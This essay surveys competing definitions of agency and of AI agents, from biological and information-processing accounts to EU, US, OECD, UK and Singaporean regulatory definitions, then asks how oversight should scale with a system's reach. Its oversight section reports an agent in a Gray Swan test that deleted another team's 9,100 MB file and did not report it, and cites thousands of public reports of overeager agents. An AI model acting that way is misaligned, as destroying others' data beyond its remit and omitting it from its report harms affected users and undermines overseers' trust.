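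A living cell is different because it makes the molecules it is made of, including those in its membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues generalise from this case. For them, an agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and helps to keep at least one other going. Any of these processes would tend to run down if isolated from the network. The network's norms come from what it needs to continue, and it acts by changing its interactions with its environment in ways that help to maintain it.

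They apply three conditions to several borderline cases:

| Case | Is it an individual? | Is it the source of the activity? | Does the activity serve its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cell that water enters by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| A person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
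| A bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On this account, a system is an agent with respect to particular interactions. The person with tremors is an agent when picking up a cup, but not with respect to the tremors. The thermostat is not an agent, because it doesn't produce or repair itself, and nothing happens to it if the room stays cold. The bacterium may starve if it swims the wrong way, whether or not anyone observes it.

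The definition doesn't require life. The processes could be patterns of brain activity or even social habits, as long as they sustain each other in the right way. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy, and again argues that it depends on how such systems are organised.

Barandiaran and colleagues also argue against boundaries drawn by observers. If an agent needs an observer to separate it from its environment, then the observer, which is also an agent, needs another observer, and so on without end. But a frame is a way of describing something and doesn't depend on anyone using it. The passenger was moving at 5 km/h relative to the carriage even if nobody measured it. Abel and colleagues can say the same about agency, so their account avoids the regress.

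The biological account answers the charge of arbitrariness more convincingly. Chemists can investigate whether a cell's processes keep each other going, and this gives them a reason to draw the boundary at the membrane and not halfway across the cell. The account also explains how a norm can belong to a system, which Russell and Norvig's external standard of success does not.

Identifying agents by self-maintenance doesn't remove every choice. Barandiaran and colleagues accept that self-maintaining networks can overlap and form hierarchies, so an observer may still have to say which network a question is about. The time scale can matter too. Many fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them cannot reproduce without each other. A wasp keeps itself going without the tree over an afternoon, but neither species would last for centuries without the other, so by the same criterion the two together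 might form a single network. Both descriptions reflect real dependencies, but over different periods.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) also argues that agency comes from within the system. It objects that interpretations of agency may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes, and proposes instead that agents have their own laws at a coarse-grained level. This makes the agent's laws the source of its actions, but someone still has to specify the coarse-grained level.

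### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object to Abel and colleagues' argument. They write that it makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself", and therefore not an objective feature. Velocity is a counterexample to this inference, since it depends on a reference frame but is still objectively measurable. The objection is stronger against the claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary.

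Brett Kagan, the first author, works at Cortical Labs, a Melbourne company that develops computers containing living neurons. The paper recommends its method for assessing cultures of neurons and puts biological neural networks in its highest class, so the company has an interest in how people classify such systems.

Kagan and colleagues argue that behaviour is a poor guide to agency. For example, an excellent poker player may lose because of bad cards, and two systems may behave alike for different reasons. Kagan and colleagues instead look at how a system transforms the information it receives, with input $I$, output $R$ and random noise $\varepsilon$.

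In *Class I*, the system only scales its input:

$$R(t) = \alpha(t)\, I(t) + \varepsilon(t).$$

The system has no memory, and the factor $\alpha$ may change over time, but not because of the input. Anyone who knows $\alpha$ can recover the input from the output, apart from the noise.

In *Class II*, the system transforms its input in a way that nobody can reverse, and it may remember earlier inputs, but the transformation $\mathcal{T}$ is fixed:

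$$R(t) = \mathcal{T}[I(t)] + \varepsilon(t).$$

In *Class III*, the transformation itself changes in response to the system's own output, according to some rule $\mathcal{G}$:

$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t).$$

They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, without claiming that all of them are.

They classify thermostats inconsistently. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and say that even a thermostat that adjusts its threshold belongs there. But they list "Bang Bang thermostats" in Class II, and "bang-bang" is an engineering term for a control that switches fully on or fully off.

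McCarthy's thermostat belongs in Class II by Kagan and colleagues' definitions. If the heat is on, the room could be at 12°C or 17°C, so the output doesn't determine the input. Between its two thresholds, the thermostat leaves the heat as it was, so its output also depends on what happened earlier. The "thermostatic switch" they simulate fits Class I, but only because it doesn't work like a thermostat. It multiplies its input by one of two fixed numbers, switching between them on a timer. The classification doesn't affect their conclusion that a thermostat is not an agent, since they rule out agency in both classes.

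The line between Class II and Class III is more important, and it depends on the observer more than they intend. Their example of Class II is an ideal memristor, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has previously received. Its response to a given voltage changes over time, but they count the transformation as fixed because its internal state changes according to a fixed law. They make a Class III device by adding slow adjustments to how strongly the memristor responds and around what level. In their simulations, the ordinary memristor kept tracing the same loop of voltage and current, while the adaptive device's loop gradually drifted.

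That difference is real, but the slow adjustments also follow fixed laws. An observer could count them as part of the device's internal state, which would give the whole device one fixed transformation and put it in Class II. An observer could reclassify any Class III system with a fixed rule $\mathcal{G}$ in the same way, by treating $\mathcal{T}_t$ as part of the system's memory. The same question about where memory ends and the rule begins came up with the mail clerk, and it applies to the artificial recurrent neural networks that Kagan and colleagues put in Class III. Once developers have frozen its weights, such a network has a changing internal state and an unchanging rule, which seems to fit Class II.

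Kagan and colleagues could reply that a system's rule consists of whatever changes much more slowly than its internal state, as the rule does in their device. This sensible convention would let researchers classify many systems by measurement. But a system's class would then depend on a choice of time scale, and Abel and colleagues include that kind of choice in a reference frame.

### A profile instead of a verdict

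Some of these choices arise only because the observer wants a yes-or-no answer. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, asks which AI systems are agents and proposes to describe each one by a profile with five dimensions:

- how goal-directed it is
- how autonomous it is
- how far it can affect the surrounding world directly
- how well it can plan for the long term
- how far it can act for reasons

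Two systems can then differ without one being more of an agent overall. For example, a chess program may plan many moves ahead but affect nothing outside the game, while a thermostat plans nothing but changes the temperature of a whole house.

A profile describes how far a system meets each dimension of agency, such as goal-directedness, instead of classifying it as an agent or a non-agent. Observers who would set different cut-offs for agency can therefore agree on the same profile. They may still disagree about how to measure each dimension, and "acting for reasons" seems especially hard to measure from outside.

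Dung's approach also leaves the observer to choose the system's boundary. A language model on its own produces only text, so its direct effect on the world is slight. If the observer includes the program that carries out the model's commands, the system can delete files or send money. Both profiles can be accurate, but assessing what damage the system could do requires the profile that includes the program.

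## Which present-day AI systems do researchers and regulators call agents?

Most current definitions of an AI agent cover a language model together with the software that carries out its commands. For example, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked the public for information about AI agent systems in January 2026, it described them as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software", which gives the model tools to take "a range of discretionary actions" (NIST, 2026).

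Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, describes a common arrangement called the reason-and-act loop. The model reasons about what to do next and outputs a tool call. The scaffolding runs the tool and returns the result to the model, and the loop repeats until the model's output indicates that the task is complete. For example, if a user asks the system to move Thursday's meeting to Friday, the model may first call a tool to read the calendar, then one to email the other participants and, once they have replied, one to change the entry.

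Almost everyone who defines the term today would call this system an agent. They disagree about systems that have no tools or follow a fixed sequence, and about what to call a group of agents that work together.

### "Agentic AI" and the older vocabulary

Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, argues that people often use "agentic AI" as a buzzword for what researchers have long called intelligent agents, and "multiagentic AI" for multi-agent systems. The word "agentic" comes from psychology. Albert Bandura popularised it in a 1986 book to describe people's capacity to act intentionally and control their own lives. By the time companies applied it to AI in the 2020s, researchers studying artificial agents already had their own definitions, journals and conferences.

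Botti's larger worry is that developers who don't know the older research will have to solve its problems again. In 1996, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents began issuing standards to let agents from different developers communicate. Researchers also designed common languages for agents' messages, procedures for negotiation, and reputation measures to help an agent decide which other agents to deal with. A company that connects language-model agents from several suppliers will face many of the same problems.

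The word "agentic" may still be useful if it covers a narrower group of systems than "agent" does. Botti gives the thermostat as an example of a simple agent, but vendors don't market thermostats as agentic AI. Weber used vendors' documents and research papers to check whether the product labels of 22 systems reflect how the systems work. Systems called "copilots" mostly had a router that matched a request to one of several predefined functions, and users confirmed the steps. Vendors later switched to "agent", usually for systems that plan and carry out several steps and show the user only the outcome.

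So vendors seem to have changed the label partly because the products had changed, though the sample is small and Weber notes that vendors often give few details. A researcher in the 1990s could have called both kinds of product agents, so the commercial use of the word makes a distinction that the older use did not.

### Several language models, or a multi-agent system?

Michael Wooldridge and Michael Luck, who helped define agents in the 1990s, later co-wrote a more specific criticism, *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025). The paper accepts that language models are reactive and pro-active, two of the four properties in the weak notion of agency, but argues that many so-called multi-agent systems of language models lack the features that earlier researchers in the field expected.

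La Malfa and colleagues first criticize these systems' social ability. Developers mostly train a language model by itself to answer users, then write prompts that give copies of it different roles, such as programmer and tester. A controlling program passes each copy's output to the next. The copies do not have to work out each other's goals or persuade each other to cooperate, because the developer has already arranged how they work together. In some systems, several copies answer the same question and the program takes a majority vote. La Malfa and colleagues regard this as an ensemble, a standard way to combine predictions. They also cite a survey that attributed 37% of failures in these systems to misalignment or poor coordination between agents.

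The second complaint is that designers of language-model systems assume too much about the environment. They tend to assume that every participant is a language model that communicates in text, whereas designers of multi-agent systems traditionally assumed little about which agents would enter. La Malfa and colleagues reviewed around 110 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that the vast majority represented the environment as text. Most of the environments were also assumed to be deterministic, meaning that the same action always has the same result. But a language model can respond differently to the same input, so a designer cannot guarantee that a procedure involving one will end in a particular state.

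Their third complaint is that agents in these systems usually take turns or work side by side without affecting each other's timing. In a truly concurrent system, an agent may receive new data before it has finished processing the last batch, so the designer must provide a queue or a way to tell the sender to wait. The agents also communicate in ordinary language, which is more ambiguous than the fixed message types that Shoham and others designed. Finally, La Malfa and colleagues object that researchers report emergent behaviour (complex behaviour that nobody designed) without a way to measure it.

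Only some of these criticisms bear on whether the systems should be called multi-agent. A multi-agent system with poor timing works less well but is still a multi-agent system, and the complaint about emergence concerns the evidence for researchers' claims. The lack of social ability is a better reason to reject the term, but the field has not always applied so high a standard. The nodes in the 1980 contract net, for example, all worked towards one shared goal. Each node did choose which tasks to bid for, though, so in that respect it was more independent than a copy of a language model, which typically takes whatever task the controlling program gives it.

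La Malfa and colleagues cite studies as evidence that language models struggle to infer others' beliefs and intentions, but most of those studies date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about current models.

Wooldridge is more welcoming in *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*. He recalls that the field began with the image of a team of experts cooperating on a problem none of them could solve alone, and writes that language models have "given new life to our old dream". He also calls agentic AI one of the most hyped areas of the most hyped technology of the century so far.

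### Any component that answers a prompt

Weber defines an AI agent far more broadly, as any component of a software system that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. Weber acknowledges that others also require tools, planning or some control over the order of events.

The definition is meant to provide a common vocabulary for describing how applications are built, from simple chats to coding agents. Lind had a similar reason for letting designers call any component an agent. Weber also identifies each agent by its prompt, above all its standing instructions, and treats the model behind it as interchangeable in principle. By this rule, two copies of one model with different instructions count as two agents, and a company that replaces the model but keeps the instructions still has the same agent.

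Some of Weber's agents do very little. In the original form of *retrieval-augmented generation*, a separate program searches a collection of documents for passages similar to the user's question and inserts them into the prompt. The language model only writes an answer from that prompt, but Weber still counts the model and its prompt as an agent. Weber also points out that a language model can only produce text, so an agent without tools cannot act. This usage causes no trouble in a diagram of a system's parts, but it would mislead someone who took the word "agent" as a sign of what the system can do.

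For that purpose, Weber reports a more informative distinction, based on what determines how many times a task calls a language model. In a fixed workflow, the programmer sets the number in advance, whereas in a reason-and-act loop it depends on when the model stops. Anyone who can read the program can check which kind it is without deciding whether the model has goals.

### How 30 systems passed and 65 did not

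The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue of agents on the market, needed a stricter test. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, decline to choose among existing definitions of "agent" or to offer a new one. They instead drew four criteria from earlier work, and a system had to meet all of them:

- **Autonomy:** it can do most of a task independently, though it may rely on the user for critical decisions.
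- **Goal complexity:** given a high-level task without step-by-step instructions, it can reliably make at least three tool calls by itself.
- **Environmental interaction:** it can choose among tools and has write access to a computer, so that it can change things as well as read them.
- **Generality:** it can handle vague instructions and adapt to new, related tasks.

The threshold of three tool calls is arbitrary, but a definite number makes it easier for different people to reach the same verdict than a criterion such as "long-term planning" would. Staufer and colleagues also say that they use words such as "choose" and "pursue" as shorthand for computational processes, without attributing human-like intentions to the systems. This is close to treating agency as a tool for analysis, except that they use the concept to decide which systems belong on a list.

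The 2025 AI Agent Index covers 30 systems, chosen from 95 candidates found mainly through searches by language models. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five work mainly through a web browser or the user's device, and 13 are platforms on which businesses build automated workflows.

The other 65 systems may well include agents, because a system also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks. It also had to attract substantial public interest or come from an important enough developer. A company's internal agent would be excluded however capable it was. The index excludes GitHub Copilot, which Staufer and colleagues consider a narrow coding tool, but includes Claude Code because people can use its code to do other kinds of work. The previous edition, AI Agent Index for 2024, listed 67 systems under different criteria, so the drop to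 30 doesn't mean there are fewer agents.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and demonstrations and ran no experiments. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 facts they looked for, including 135 of the 240 about safety. Their verdicts therefore depend partly on how companies describe their own products, and may overrate a system whose developer exaggerates what it can do.

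### Official definitions

Some governments have avoided choosing between a broad definition of an agent and a strict one. In its FAQ answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*, the European Commission states that agents are "not a separate category" under the Act, the EU's main law on AI, and that the term has no legal definition. The Commission reports broad agreement that an agent must be able to receive and process input from its environment and use it to take actions that may affect that environment, for example by calling a function in another program. The Act covers agents because its definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to include them.

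Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, consider that legislators deliberately left "agent" undefined. The legislators defined an AI system without reference to its architecture so that they would not have to revise the definition whenever the technology changed. That definition refers to "varying levels of autonomy", possible adaptation after deployment, and outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent satisfies every part of it.

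Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that the European lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions. The Commission itself calls its views preliminary. But Lagodinsky's worry seems to apply more to the rules than to the definition, because it is hard to see how acting more autonomously could stop a system from counting as an AI system.

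A model's degree of agency still matters under the Act. The Commission explains that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive when officials determine whether it poses a systemic risk. If it does, its developer has extra duties.

Singapore, by contrast, has written separate guidance for agents. Its government announced the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI at Davos in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026) and updated it in May. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes the systems the framework covers as capable of autonomous planning, reasoning and action. Withers, another law firm, adds in *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems* (2026) that they can adapt to new information and interact with other agents and systems to complete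 tasks for people.

The US request for information also concerns agents specifically. Security Boulevard's *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) interprets it as excluding standard retrieval-augmented generation and customer-service bots. That seems right for a bot that only answers questions. But Nannini and colleagues describe customer-service agents that process refunds and change orders. Such a bot would appear to fit NIST's description, since it has a model, scaffolding and tools, and the description does not depend on a product's purpose.

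The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose definition of an AI system many governments have borrowed, published *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* in February 2026. The paper identifies the features that existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI mention most often and matches them to the parts of the OECD's definition of an AI system. The OECD's summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, distinguishes the two terms, which many people use interchangeably. An *AI agent* perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, uses tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapts to changing inputs. *Agentic AI* generally means several coordinated AI agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little supervision.

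Botti would probably say that the second definition describes a multi-agent system under another name. The distinction is also not yet standard. Weber finds that some writers use "agentic AI" for single agents as well.

Regulators also disagree on whether an agent needs a language model. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article from the French data-protection authority's digital innovation laboratory, compares several European definitions. Spain's data-protection authority describes an agent as an AI system that "uses language models to achieve objectives". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office counts as an agent any software or system that can carry out tasks with varying levels of sophistication and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner that follows simple rules is therefore an agent by the British definition but not by the Spanish one. A chatbot without tools could be an agent by the Spanish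 definition if answering a question counts as an objective.

### Two scales with the same words at different levels

In March 2026, a forum of four UK regulators published a discussion paper that ranks AI services by autonomy. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) (the initials stand for Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum) describes five levels:

1. A *tool* does only what the user asks at that moment, such as summarising a document.
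2. An *assistant* can plan a few steps and use approved tools such as a calendar, but leaves it to the user to carry out what it proposes.
3. An *operator* completes a limited piece of work from start to finish once the user authorises it, for example by submitting an expense claim.
4. A *collaborator* starts and coordinates work without constant prompting, and asks for approval of high-impact decisions.
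5. An *autonomous actor* makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself with little human help.

Staufer and colleagues use another five-level scale, which Feng, McDonald and Zhang published in 2025 and the DRCF also cites. It is based on the role of the *user*, so some words appear in both scales but at different levels.

| Level | The user's role (Feng, McDonald and Zhang) | The system's role (DRCF) |
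|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Tool |
| 2 | Collaborator | Assistant |
| 3 | Consultant | Operator |
| 4 | Approver | Collaborator |
| 5 | Observer | Autonomous actor |

In the AI Agent Index, "collaborator" is the minimum level of autonomy for inclusion, but the DRCF uses the word for a level it called mostly theoretical, so the two uses are not equivalent.

The scales also give different impressions of how autonomous current systems are. The AI Agent Index places chat agents at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5, where the user only approves or watches. The index requires at least level 2, so level 1 presumably refers to some ways of using a product that can also do more. The DRCF, writing three months after the index's cut-off date, placed most practical deployments at the second and third levels of its own scale. Both may be right, since a browser agent that books a flight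 while its user watches is at level 5 on the scale the index uses but only an operator on the DRCF's, because it has finished one limited piece of work and has not managed resources or improved itself.

A system's level can also differ between design and use. The index puts business platforms at levels 1 to 2 while someone is designing a workflow, when the user makes most of the decisions. It puts them at levels 3 to 5 once the workflow is running, which may happen with nobody present.

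The DRCF is less clear about where agency begins. It contrasts agents with assistants, and says that retrieving information is not enough because an agent uses information in a cycle of planning and acting to complete multi-step tasks. By that test, a tool at level 1 is not an agent. Yet the same paper refers to agentic systems in finance "at the tool, assistant and operator levels". It also cites Russell and Norvig's 1995 chapter for the idea that agents take in data, make decisions and carry out actions, although that chapter's definition is broad enough to include a clock. The DRCF did not intend the paper as policy, so these inconsistencies have no legal effect.

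### A survey that faults eleven definitions

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that official definitions misdescribe how agents work. They collected definitions from eleven sources, including the EU AI Act, NIST's risk management framework and guidance from New Zealand and New South Wales. They compared each with their own definition, which they based on the documentation of six developers: Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. They found fault with all eleven and identified four recurring errors.

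- **Anthropomorphism:** official texts describe agents as reasoning and deciding, although a language model only predicts the next piece of text.
- **Architectural conflation:** the European Data Protection Supervisor and a report for the Commission reserve "agentic AI" for several agents working together.
- **The levels-of-autonomy fallacy:** regulators treat autonomy as a matter of degree, although moving from a single response to a loop with tools is a change of structure.
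- **The learning-and-memory myth:** some texts say that agents learn from experience, although developers usually fix the model's weights before release and the software merely adds stored text to later prompts.

Osmond and Jego fear that regulators who make these errors will try to govern a model's supposed judgement. They would prefer regulators to look at what developers control, such as the instructions in the prompt, the tools a model may use and the data it can access.

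Osmond and Jego's second criticism is the most persuasive. A single model that can write to a company's database may do much more harm than several models that only exchange messages. But that doesn't make it a mistake to define agentic AI as requiring several agents, because the OECD has a separate name for single agents, and people who study coordination failures need a name for groups. The definition would cause trouble if a law covered agentic AI and left out single agents, but Osmond and Jego report that no major law or treaty has a widely adopted definition of agentic AI.

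The charge of anthropomorphism also applies to Osmond and Jego's own definition, which describes a system "autonomously perceiving context, planning, and executing multi-step actions". Such words are hard to avoid because, as McCarthy argued, mental terms are often the easiest way to describe a program. Osmond and Jego also claim that a developer's instructions strictly limit what an agent does. Permissions can set strict limits, since a model without access to a database cannot change it. Instructions in a prompt are less reliable because, as La Malfa and colleagues point out, a language model is not guaranteed to follow a safety procedure every time. Regulators therefore have some reason to care about how a model chooses its actions, as well as what it is permitted to access.

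Osmond and Jego overlook differences between loops when they object to levels of autonomy. Some loops require a person's approval before every action, some only before payments, and some never. Osmond and Jego define autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and its execution, but a system can lack that step for some actions and have it for others, as Maes and Kozierok's mail clerk did. They also call some systems "highly agentic", which is itself a judgement of degree.

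The mail clerk is also a problem for Osmond and Jego's fourth criticism, since its makers said the program learned when it stored new examples. Osmond and Jego are right that stored text does not change a model's weights. But whether the whole system learns depends on whether the observer counts the system's memory as part of its rule, and that choice is not an engineering error.

Some of Osmond and Jego's sources are poor examples of official thinking in 2026. The eleven sources include a working paper by two academics and a press release from the Bank of Singapore. For Singapore's government, they used a general framework from 2020, although its framework for agentic AI had appeared two months before their article. They used the OECD's 2024 recommendation rather than its 2026 paper. The most damaging omission is NIST's January 2026 request, which describes agents by their scaffolding and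 tools, the features they accuse regulators of ignoring. They also blame the regulators' errors on a lack of engineers among the drafters, but present no evidence of who the drafters were.

### Three systems under four definitions

Three cases make the definitions easier to compare. The first is a chatbot with no tools, which can only reply in text. The second is a fixed workflow in which a language model picks one of five departments for each email a company receives, and a program forwards the email there. The third is a coding agent that receives a description of a bug and works for hours without help from other agents, editing files and running tests in a reason-and-act loop.

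The verdicts below apply each definition's wording to the case. For the AI Agent Index, they use only the four criteria for agency.

| | Weber | Staufer and colleagues | European Commission | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot without tools | Agent | Not an agent | Probably not an agent | Probably not an agent |
| Fixed email workflow | Contains an agent | Not an agent | Probably an agent | Doubtful |
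| Coding agent | Agent | Agent, if it can adapt to related tasks | Agent | AI agent, but not agentic AI |

Weber counts a chatbot as an agent because it takes a prompt and returns a response. Staufer and colleagues require write access to a computer, which a chatbot lacks. The Commission and the OECD both require an agent to act on its environment. A persuasive answer can affect its reader, and the AI Act counts content among the outputs that can influence an environment. But if replying were enough, every chatbot would be an agent, and little would remain of the distinction between agents and other AI that the Commission is trying to describe.

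Ordinary usage is closer to Weber's. Darous observes that people call even the simplest chatbots "conversational agents". A product's status can also change while its name stays the same. ChatGPT was only a language model when OpenAI released it in November 2022. It gained web browsing in 2023, which the DRCF would not consider enough to make it an agent, and in June 2025 it gained a standard way to operate many other applications.

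The definitions give different answers for the *workflow* because the model chooses a department but does not control what happens next, since the program always forwards the email. The Commission requires only that a system process input and act on the result, so the workflow as a whole seems to qualify. Staufer and colleagues ask whether the system can plan and choose its tools, and this one can do neither. Weber's answer depends on where one draws the boundary, because the model with its prompt is an agent, while the workflow is a process that contains it. The OECD's description could support either answer, since the workflow acts on its environment and responds to different emails but does not really use tools "as needed".

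A business could build this workflow on one of the platforms in the AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues assessed the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up on each platform, so a customer may use a listed platform to build something that doesn't meet the index's criteria.

All four definitions count the *coding agent* as an agent, although Staufer and colleagues require some versatility, so a system that could repair only one kind of fault might not qualify. The OECD also has a separate term, agentic AI. The coding agent resembles agentic AI in working for a long time with little supervision, but differs in working alone.

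A small change to the software can change this last classification. Weber found that the coding agents of four major providers can all hand parts of a task to subagents. If this one did the same, it would probably count as agentic AI under the OECD's definition, even if it edited the same files and ran the same tests. La Malfa and colleagues might still hesitate to call it a multi-agent system, since one model would direct all the subagents.

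## Should oversight depend on whether a system is an agent?

Weber, Staufer and colleagues, and the European Commission could give three different answers about whether the email workflow is an agent, but all three would agree about what it does. It forwards each email to one of five departments, and the worst it can do is choose the wrong one. The person in charge of it can decide how much oversight it needs (monitoring, approval, logging, testing or the power to stop it) by considering the possible damage, without settling whether it is an agent.

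The tool view supports this approach. If people describe a system as an agent because the description serves a purpose, an overseer should use whichever description helps prevent harm. The remaining questions are whether treating the system as pursuing a goal would predict behaviour that matters, and what the system can affect.

Whether a system is an agent is a separate question from how much damage it can do. A payroll program that can move a firm's money could do great damage, but its behavior is easy to predict from its rules, so the firm can test it on sample time sheets and check the totals. The best way to predict a chess program is to assume that it wants to win, but the program affects nothing outside the game. A program that both pursues a goal and can move money is harder to oversee than either, because it may reach its goal in a way that nobody thought to test.

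This argument doesn't depend on claim (c), that there is no further fact about whether something is an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues regard a bacterium as a genuine agent and doubt that robots are, but they could still want closer oversight of a surgical robot than of a harmless bacterium. The argument assumes, however, that the aim of oversight is to prevent harm. If people wanted to blame or punish the system itself, it might matter whether its goals were really its own.

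### The costs of the two mistakes

An overseer can fail to notice that a system is pursuing a goal, or can treat a simple program as if it had one.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example of the behaviour that an overseer making the first mistake would miss. In a test by the security startup Gray Swan, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. An overseer who thought of the agent as following a clean-up rule would check that it had applied the rule correctly. One who thought of it as trying to free up space would also ask what else it might delete.

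Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 43% of them as overeagerness, and rated 121 as severe and 1,468 as involving no real damage. Nobody has verified the reports, and people rarely post about an agent that did its job, so the collection can't show how often agents misbehave.

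Treating a simple program as an agent wastes time and money on approvals and logs it doesn't need. It can also lead people to look for the wrong fault. Someone who asks why a payroll program "wanted" to underpay the staff may overlook an out-of-date tax table. Unnecessary approvals can also make other systems less safe. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) warns that users who stop paying attention may approve actions without properly considering them.

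A simple calculation shows how to weigh the two mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that the system is pursuing a goal in a way that matters, $M$ the cost of missing this, and $F$ the cost of overseeing a simple program as if it were an agent. If the extra oversight would prevent the harm, it is worth having when $pM > (1-p)F$, or

$$p > \frac{F}{M+F}.$$

The evidence needed to justify oversight depends on what the system can affect. If missing the behaviour would do 99 times as much harm as unnecessary oversight, the threshold is a 1% probability. It rises to 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful. Orseau and colleagues' test gave the randomly moving triangle an 8% probability of being an agent. That hardly matters for a triangle on a grid, but 8% would be well above the 1% threshold for a program with access to a bank account.

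### Grading systems instead of sorting them

Overseers rarely have to choose between full oversight and none, so several researchers have proposed grading systems by how agentic they are. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- *underspecification*, or how far it can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do so
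- *directness of impact*, or how far it affects the world without a person in between
- *goal-directedness*, or how far it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a measurable objective
- *long-term planning*, or how far its decisions depend on each other or look far ahead

For example, someone who uses a search engine to review the literature on a topic has to choose the search terms, read the papers and write the review. A program that does all of this when given only the topic is more agentic than the search engine.

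Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. But they insist that ascribing agency to a system does not shift any moral responsibility from people to it.

Selecting systems by these characteristics still requires a cut-off. The 2024 AI Agent Index covered systems that combined them "to some significant degree", which leaves a lot to its compilers' judgement. Only 19.4% of the listed systems had a published safety policy, and fewer than 10% had a reported external safety evaluation.

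Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI also proposed in 2023 that "agenticness" comes in degrees. They define agentic systems as ones that consistently help to achieve goals over a long period "without their behavior having been specified in advance" (quoted in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, 2025). A system can do this more or less consistently, and for longer or shorter periods. Unlike Chan and colleagues' list, the definition doesn't include how directly a system affects the world, so an overseer would have to consider that separately.

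Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system a profile of four scores from 0 to 5, each relevant to a different decision about oversight. *Autonomy* affects how closely people should monitor the system. *Efficacy*, the system's power to change its environment, affects how strong the safeguards should be. *Goal complexity* affects how hard it is to check that the system is doing what people want, and *generality* affects whether rules for one sector are enough.

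They rate a Waymo self-driving car at 2 for generality and ChatGPT-3.5 at 3, because the car can only drive. But the car scores 4 for both autonomy and efficacy, compared with 2 for the chatbot. A single score for agency would hide this difference.

The efficacy score combines the kind of environment a system is in with how much the system can change it. In a *mediated* environment, the system affects the outside world only through people.

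| Impact | Simulated environment | Mediated environment | Physical environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The table treats complete control of a simulation as equal to a slight effect on the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer it only as a rough guide and say the weights may need adjusting.

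Feng and colleagues grade only autonomy, using five user roles that range from operator to observer. The AI Agent Index later adopted these roles. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose a system's level of autonomy separately from its abilities. Their example is a program that researches the economic effects of generative AI. With the same model and tools, it can suggest search terms while the user does the research, or write the whole report while the user watches.

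They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it runs all day without supervision. A program with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

### An email program before and after it can pay

Suppose a language-model program reads a person's email and writes a summary every morning. Its owner later lets it send email and pay bills from a bank account. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales suggest roughly these scores:

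| | Reads and summarises | Also sends and pays |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1, because it does a single automated task | 3 if the owner approves payments, 4 if it normally pays alone |
| Efficacy | 0 for the mailbox, 2 if one counts its effect on the owner | At least 3 |
| Goal complexity | 1, because it pursues one simple goal | 3, because paying the month's bills involves several subgoals |
| Generality | 2, because its tasks are closely related | 2 |

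Efficacy is the hardest to score. With read-only access, the program can't change the mailbox, which suggests a score of 0, but it can still affect the world through its reader. If the summary describes a fake invoice as genuine, the owner may pay it. After the change, the scale has no obvious place for an online payment, which needs no human intermediary but doesn't move a physical object. The 3 follows Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which could also act through other programs.

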